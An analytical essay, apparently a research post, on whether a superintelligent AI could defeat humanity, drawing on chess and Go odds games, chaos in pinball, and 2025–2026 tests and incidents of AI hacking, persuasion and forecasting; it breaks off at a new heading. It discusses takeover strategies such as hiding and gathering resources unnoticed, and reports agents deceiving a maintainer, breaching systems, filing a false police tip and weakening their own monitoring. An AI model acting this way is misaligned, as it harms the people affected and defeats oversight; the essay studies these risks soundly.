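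Another weak point is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whoever made it. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle a person could, but Deep Blue examined 200 million moves a second, so someone checking one move a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. A second computer could reproduce the calculations in time, and the person reading its output would not have to be good at chess. Developers who have a copy of an AI can likewise experiment on it. Yampolskiy's proof excludes prediction by unaided thought but not by experiment, which fails for more ordinary reasons, such as not being able to reproduce the real situation closely enough.

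People can also learn some of what a superhuman player knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that did not appear in human games. They showed positions illustrating these ideas to four top grandmasters, who all became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had first discarded any idea that another AI program could not learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people can't learn. They also had full access to the program. Developers might have the same access to a hostile AI, but not if it had escaped and kept learning.

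Even a flawless proof that an AI is unpredictable would not show that it would win. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI might baffle people while being less capable than they are, because it tries options they rarely consider. Most anecdotes about programs doing something unexpected may be examples of this.

### Noughts and crosses, chess and pinball

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot imagine or search all its options. In a stronger form, we would not recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to us. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on what it is doing as well as how clever it is.

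In noughts and crosses, a person can work through every option, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. If you have two noughts in a row and an empty square beside them, you can predict with certainty that a superintelligence trying not to lose will put a cross there. Yampolskiy's proof needs an exception for simple games but doesn't include one. Arbital makes one by restricting the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

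Chess is well past that limit. Bilalić and colleagues cite estimates of 10⁴⁰ legal positions and 10¹²⁰ possible games, compared with about 10⁷⁵ atoms in the universe. A chess player can at least list every legal next move, but nobody can list every move open to a government or an army. Games are also played in the real world, where players have options the rules don't mention. An example on Arbital is a noughts-and-crosses program that offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

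More options can make the future too hard for anyone to predict, which limits how much they favour the cleverer side. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where tiny differences in the ball's path grow so large after a few bounces that no intelligence could predict where it will go. This counts against stories in which an AI says one odd sentence to an engineer, who then speaks to a colleague in a slightly different tone, and so on until the AI rules the world, because nobody could plan that far through a chain of human reactions. This objection is much weaker against an AI that adjusts as it goes. People can't forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, but they can influence it a little by seeding clouds, as long as they keep responding to what the weather does.

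In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman use chaos as a general objection to the chess analogy. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to work. They would rather have an AI engineer than an AI chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6, even though the executives and mayors had to plan further ahead.

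The Swedish scores are weak evidence for this. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 people averaged only 0.4, and those who ran the largest firms scored higher. AI Impacts adds that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would lower their average score even if intelligence helped them a lot. A sample of humans also can't show what happens far above the human range. The objection is still serious, because if chaos reduces the advantage of greater ability, an AI could be as far above people as a chess engine is above Carlsen and yet win real conflicts only somewhat more often than they do.

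### No rating for this contest

The forecast for Carlsen rests on thousands of games under fixed rules. Nobody has a record of wars between AI and humanity, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that Yudkowsky's own example depends on a record, since people expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten nearly everybody before. The commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. But that holds only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather, which you learn by using it. In chess the two sides also start with equal armies, and even a much stronger player can lose after giving away enough pieces.

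Confidence that an AI would win therefore has to rest on something other than a record of such conflicts, usually the argument that general ability has carried over to new contests before. Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although the people in both were the same species, and that there is little reason to think ours is the first generation to have found all the important laws of nature. More recently, in AI, Deep Blue could play only chess, but AlphaZero mastered both Go and chess with the same learning method, and Bilalić and colleagues note that related methods later succeeded at video games and in biology.

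The historical comparison supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. The twentieth century had more knowledge, more people and far more factories than the tenth, but its people did not have better brains. As Barak and Edelman put it, Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later. A new AI would begin with roughly the knowledge people already have and almost none of their factories, so it would have to make discoveries and find ways to use them while its opponents were still in control.

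AlphaZero is better evidence that one method can succeed in many domains, but it learned each game separately, by playing against itself under exact rules. An AI could not practise a takeover like that. However, a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly all mental work, so its skill would not be confined to board games. It would probably be the better strategist even in a conflict it had never fought. With a rating, we could judge how much better, and whether that would make up for humanity's head start in everything else. The closest available substitute is results from narrower contests, such as breaking into computer networks or changing people's minds, but nobody has a formula for using those results to predict the outcome of the whole conflict.

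## How far can skill make up for fewer resources?

A hostile AI would begin with very few resources, because people would own the armies, the factories and the computers it ran on. Odds games between people and chess engines are a small test of how far skill can make up for such a shortage. Chess players have long evened up mismatches by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the game, such as the queen at queen odds. Carlsen's poor prospects against an engine in ordinary chess don't show how much resources matter, because both sides start with the same sixteen pieces.

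### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, since the amateur can't expect to win. The blogger titotal tested this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*

titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100. The opponent was the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. On equal terms, the rating formula gives titotal one point in roughly 1.3 million games. Without its queen, however, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops it lost about half. Without a rook it won some 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more to get a win. At knight odds titotal lost every time.

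titotal's method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity. Chess players count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. At queen odds titotal started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and there are fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although it is worth only a point less, because a rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game. By the time titotal's came out, Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

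The samples are small, but one win would have been enough to make titotal's logical point. Miles's reasoning that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent also implies that Stockfish would win even when playing without a queen.

### The wrong kind of skill

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that titotal had chosen an unsuitable opponent in Stockfish. Its developers had tuned it for ordinary chess, in which both sides start with a queen.

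Stockfish also chooses its moves as if the other player will always find the best reply. That is sensible in an even game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play. It therefore tends to pick the move that delays defeat the longest, even if another would set a trap that most amateurs fall into. One reader noticed the same fault when practising endgames. Stockfish would move its king away to postpone checkmate, leaving its other pieces undefended and making the win easy.

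Human grandmasters handle a shortage of pieces better than Stockfish did. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, once gave away his queen early in every game and still climbed to a rating of 2500 in fast games on chess.com. He knew what weaker players tend to overlook. Stockfish was far stronger than Nakamura, but it had no way to use an opponent's likely mistakes.

One reader wondered whether somebody could use the huge online collections of human games to build an engine that did. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, later built one.

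### Leela without a rook

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes two matches at knight odds that show the change. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary version of Leela, adjusted to expect weaker opposition, and won six games, lost two and drew two. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, played a version trained specially for the handicap. He won one game, lost six and drew seven.

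*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the developers trained the new version on games between Leela, playing a knight down, and an engine imitating strong human players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network was trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The network learned how to play with missing pieces and what people tend to overlook.

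Searching deeper could make the special version play worse. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman says that a deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and it then plays to lose as slowly as possible, like Stockfish. The developers therefore limited it to about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, or roughly a second of computation, and to 800 at queen odds. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a search method that reduces the problem and added about 150 rating points against people online. An AI trying to overcome a large material disadvantage would likewise benefit from predicting human mistakes accurately, and might gain little from extra thinking if it couldn't.

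Later results come from Kaufman's forum posts, including *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and from two of the project's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and an hour or more in classical chess.

| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
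| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average rating 2714) | Blitz | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem (average rating 2166) | Classical | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, in return for one knight | Jeffery Xiong (blitz rating over 2700) | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

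Xiong was the only person to win that last challenge, which offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

In Jerusalem the players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, Leela kept the positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. By Stockfish's measure, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 92%.

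titotal would have had a much harder time against this opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts Leela's strength at queen odds between 2000 and 2700, depending on how long the human has to think. titotal's rating for longer games on Lichess, the site where Leela plays, was 1600. Even at the bottom of Leela's range the gap is 400 points:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 0.09

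So titotal scored 90% against Stockfish without a queen but could expect about 9% against Leela without one. The 9% is rough because the formula is meant for games without a handicap. The online results may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a smaller handicap while the losers keep trying, and that Leela's quick replies tempt people to hurry. Its rough guess is that this inflates Leela's ratings by a couple of hundred points. Subtracting 200 points would raise titotal's expected score to about 24%.

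### What the extra pieces are worth

Leela's skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, but only up to a point. A beginner who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without bishops or knights. This left Leela with few moves to choose from, and once some of its remaining pieces were gone, the beginner could check each possible reply for danger.

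Human players also do much better against Leela when they have more time. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess a player rated 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated 2600 at knight odds. On that estimate, Carlsen should comfortably beat it in a long game with an extra knight. Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, was leading Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one classical game left in their January 2025 match. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 points better in blitz than in classical chess, so much of its success against the world's best came from how little time they had. The blitz results are still relevant, since a fast-thinking AI might be able to force people to decide quickly. Chess limits this advantage because an engine has to wait for its opponent to move.

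The value of extra material also depends on who has it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that a knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an opponent of international master strength, around 600 to students rated about 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably blunder a piece away. If people are good at using their factories and armies, their head start over an AI is worth a lot, as a knight is to a master. One LessWrong reader thought people are more like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. Nobody has a way to measure how good people are at running the world, because they have only competed with each other at it.

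### A champion with a blind spot

In the board game Go, players even out a mismatch by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start. Another LessWrong reader reported that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, can give the best human players three or four stones and still have an even game. Yet players much weaker than the best humans can beat KataGo with no handicap.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

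The weakness was hard to repair. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a more drastic attempt, which used a different kind of neural network, the vision transformer. The resulting program was strong enough to beat professionals in two games out of three, but it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. The weakness may come from the way these programs learn, or from deep learning in general, rather than from one design.

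A rating gap predicts results against the sort of opponents who produced the ratings, but the prediction can fail completely against an opponent who plays quite differently. If a superintelligence has learned in a similar way, it may have weaknesses too, and people might beat it despite being far less clever.

But people would have to find the weakness first. Wang and colleagues trained their attacking programs against KataGo, and these could lose games without harm. People would not be able to practise like this against an AI that had escaped. KataGo also keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it, whereas a general AI might notice why it was losing. A weakness matters only if the opponent can steer the game towards it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish understands some positions less well than people do but still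 beats everyone.

People have blind spots too, as Leela's opponents discovered. The Go results favour whoever has had more chances to study the other side, more than they favour humans over AI.

### Twelve bounces

A Go or chess player can see the whole board and work out exactly what each move will do. In pinball, small errors grow too fast for that. AI Impacts calculates how fast for a simplified machine in which a ball bounces between three round disks without friction or loss of speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the disks are at least L = 5 cm apart.

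Suppose that the ball is very slightly to one side of where you think it is, by a distance d. It then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface is off by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles this to 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least

2L/R × d = (2 × 5 ÷ 2) × d = 5d

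Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five again. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after twelve bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Better instruments can't help, because under quantum mechanics, measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would make its speed less certain.

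The calculation also shows that a large advantage in precision can improve prediction only a little. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely extends this to about twelve. By analogy, an AI might know far more than any human about an organisation or a market but predict only a little further ahead.

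Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper, aim carefully at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball, and catch it again. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the player only has to predict a short, orderly stretch of the ball's motion.

Chaos therefore rules out a long takeover plan fixed in advance, but not one that the AI corrects as it goes. To make corrections, though, the AI has to keep watching and acting, and each correction gives people another chance to notice it. It also has to find a route made mostly of predictable steps. Some goals may have no such route, and then the cleverer side's advantage shows up only on average, over many attempts. One LessWrong reader made this point about world domination, which might be a single contest.

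### Off the board

In chess, pieces don't change sides and players can't hide them. titotal accepts that in a real conflict, secrets, betrayal, new technology and a much wider choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side. A LessWrong reader went further and argued that a cleverer but poorer side should hide, make alliances and gather resources secretly until it is no longer poorer. On this view, an AI that declares war on the world's armies from a single data centre is choosing a worse plan than an ordinary person would. The AI's starting resources may therefore matter less than whether it can add to them unnoticed.

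titotal's reply would be that people may catch it early. An AI in that position would depend on humans for electricity while facing "all the worlds militaries combined", a far greater handicap than a missing queen. Whether they would catch it is partly a contest of intelligence too, but the defenders have the advantage of owning the computers.

The lack of fixed rules can also help the defenders. One reader argued that human institutions are so badly designed that a determined non-human opponent could bring them down, citing Nazi Germany's forging of British banknotes. Another replied that a government flooded with forgeries could issue new notes and use tax and bank records to restore people's wealth. Unlike a losing chess player, governments can change the rules in an emergency, but they need to recognise the emergency and have time to respond.

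Leela's scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that an AI could overcome a lack of resources. Leela learned to win without a rook by playing hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitate humans, under the exact rules of the real contest. Stockfish, which has superhuman skill but had no such practice, lost to an amateur. A superintelligence would be much more adaptable than Stockfish, but it could practise only parts of a takeover, such as persuading people.

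titotal says that chess cannot settle what a queen corresponds to in a conflict between humanity and an AI. Even within chess, experts badly misjudged what an extra queen was worth. Within two years of the Leela project starting to give odds, a player with an extra queen needed to be close to international master strength just to break even against Leela in blitz. Kaufman doubts that anybody expected this at the start.

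## What do tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about AI as an attacker?

Breaking into a computer network is closer to a real conflict than chess, where both sides know the rules, and researchers can measure how well an AI does it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent attacks over many steps without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest range so far.

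### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody deliberately left a way in. The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, and had to work out how.

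OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) puts the missing twelfth down to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, can't have been typical.)

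Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model never fails. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of twelve straight successes is p¹². Setting that equal to 5% gives

p¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78

The true success rate could therefore be somewhat below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be below about 78%.

AISI's earlier results show how quickly this changed. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The counts for the two older ranges come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

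| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
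| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so it resembles the twenty-step plan discussed earlier. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, the two versions of Mythos Preview would have these success rates per step:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963 and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

An improvement of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the number of completed attacks. But an agent in a range fails a step because it gets stuck, whereas the attacker in the earlier example failed because someone noticed it. AISI explained earlier in the year that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alert. The ranges therefore measured whether a model could get through a network, but not whether it could avoid detection.

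Zero Energy only partly fixes this. Automatic protection software ran on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, and more than 42 to notice GPT-6 Astra. The models also began closer to their goal than AISI intended, because a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates.

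Some other differences from a real company could have made the task harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, while most large organisations have many such machines. AISI also thinks a bigger budget or better supporting software could have improved the models' results.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which matters a great deal when judging what a criminal could do with the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing safeguards matter less when judging the danger from a hostile AI, because training a model to refuse requests is no protection if the model itself is hostile. Separate monitoring software might still stop it.

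Results on real software are less one-sided. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed most of the challenges, whereas it succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy.

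OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. Zero Energy fits the description fairly well, except that the target was a simulation and nobody was defending it.

### Better than a champion debater, in text

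An AI without a body needs people to do things for it, so persuasion may matter as much as hacking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

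| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

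The AI's lead over the coached debaters came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

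So this is an advantage in speed, rather like Leela's in blitz, and is not evidence that the AI understands people better than a champion debater does. The practical effect may be the same if an AI can choose the pace. Someone who insisted on short, slow messages would still face a persuader about as good as the best humans tested.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21p. This shows people acting on what an AI tells them, though the stakes were very low.

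The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Donors showed no detectable effect after four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hints

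Participants in Hackenburg's study had agreed to discuss policy with a chatbot at length, which few people do by choice. A chatbot that forces the subject is easy to spot. For example, in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single openly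 persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those shifts would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hints may have had no effect on that measure.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers had added features that nudged everyone towards economic topics. But the lack of opportunities wasn't the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as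 slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to be persuasive. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively, but at a greater risk of being caught.

Neither experiment is very close to what a hostile AI would need. A small shift in public opinion about basic income would be of no obvious use to it, but an engineer who does what it asks would be very useful. Getting the engineer to carry out a single request might be enough, even if they had second thoughts later. But people are more careful about protecting a data centre than about changing their minds on a policy they have barely thought about.

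There is little evidence on AI persuasion from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, it should be visibly working by now, and finds no sign that it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that laboratory results will easily turn into influence. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect, from manipulation, which relies on deception.

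That distinction matters because deception does seem to work outside the laboratory. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Humans planned these schemes and AI helped with the disguise, but they still show that an employer may hire someone under an invented identity.

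### Level with the professionals

A strategist also has to predict what will happen. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly runs contests between bots and professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in that summer's round. But if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93% of the time.

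The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 by spring 2026. In a different comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly puts AI about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

In the summer round, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining all 274 bots into a team didn't help, because the weaker bots lowered its score, and it finished 12 points behind the professionals. This is a reason not to assume that more AI copies make a smarter group, although a team of copies of the best bot would not have had weaker members.

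Two seasons of near-equality between the bots and the professionals are hard to interpret. Barak and Edelman would expect this result if the world is too chaotic for anybody to see much further ahead than good forecasters already do. The bots could also have been improving quickly and happened to be passing the professionals at the time. Forecasting contests also don't test the ability to predict how people will react to the forecaster's own moves, which a takeover would require.

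### Agents on other people's systems

In 2026, agents also acted on real systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Over the summer, AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. During this work, a model acted outside its task and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI said it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world", Mobile Europe reported.

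AISI had intentionally given the model internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, so the model had not escaped. AISI also found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. CyberScoop adds that several agents sometimes worked on a task together, with one leaving notes for another on the public site GitHub. This is a small piece of evidence on the coordination problem that Karnofsky's reader raised, because the agents did cooperate, though anybody could read their notes.

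The developers themselves disclosed a larger number of incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the government heard about it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

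Anthropic published a similar account in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In a July case, covered by Fortune in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident.

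These agents did little damage, but that doesn't show how much a hostile agent could do, because as far as anyone has established, they were not trying to do damage. Most seem to have been pursuing an assigned task too persistently. The delays in finding them are more informative, because a hostile agent would benefit from such delays just as much. But an agent trying hard to stay hidden might take longer to find than these did, or might attract attention sooner because its actions were more noticeable.

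Sources disagree on whether newer models do this less often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The software supply chain is the set of shared components that other programs depend on. Both findings could be right, since the tests differ, but neither justifies assuming that the next model will behave well.

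### From a hacked network to a takeover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems did not have the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though some showed early signs of them. The report came out in February, two months before any model completed The Last Ones and ten months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The evidence most directly relevant to that judgement is the later hacking results, the AISI incident, in which a model tried to deceive somebody without being told to, and two cases covered in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

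The February judgement therefore no longer describes the best models, but its conclusion may still be right. None of these results shows an AI that people could not stop, and none tests whether an AI could copy itself and keep running against its owners' wishes.

A takeover would also have to happen on a far larger scale. Zero Energy was one small network, and each of Hackenburg's conversations was with one person. An attacker would have to get into many real networks, which differ from one another, either at about the same time or one after another without the first victims warning the rest. This is a bigger obstacle than money, since $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

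An attacking AI would then have to keep what it had taken. The agents in Zero Energy finished as soon as they gained control, so the test doesn't show whether they could hold a network once its owners tried to take it back. Owners can restore backups, replace machines or unplug them. Persuasion has a similar problem, since most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off within months.

Physical means are even further away. The closest test is Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, where the only success in AISI's spring results was three runs out of ten. An AI that could disrupt a real power station would not necessarily be able to run one, and it would need the electricity. It could instead try to get people to do the physical work, but the best experimental evidence for that so far involves only 21p for charity.

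None of these tests included an opponent who responded to the AI. The network's owners never noticed an intrusion, and Tesla doesn't change its deliveries to make a forecast wrong. In the real incidents, people did respond once they knew. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and AISI changed the security of its own tests. But they took weeks or months to find out, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over a network.

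## Could defenders with AI of their own hold out?

In a real conflict, unlike in AISI's simulated networks, the people under attack could use AI too. Whether that would save them depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attack relative to the cost of defence at a given level of technology. Householders can hold out against much richer burglars if it takes a £2,000 drill to open a £20 lock, but probably not if a £20 drill opens a £2,000 lock.

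AI could favor either attackers or defenders. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that would let an intruder in, and a publicly available AI tool finds 95 of them. Developers who run the tool before releasing the program can fix those 95. An attacker with the same tool then finds nothing, because it misses the same five flaws. But an attacker with a slightly better tool, which finds those 95 and three more, has three ways in and needs only one. Defenders are therefore safe if they have equally good AI and use it first, but even slightly worse AI leaves them vulnerable.

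### Both sides get the technology

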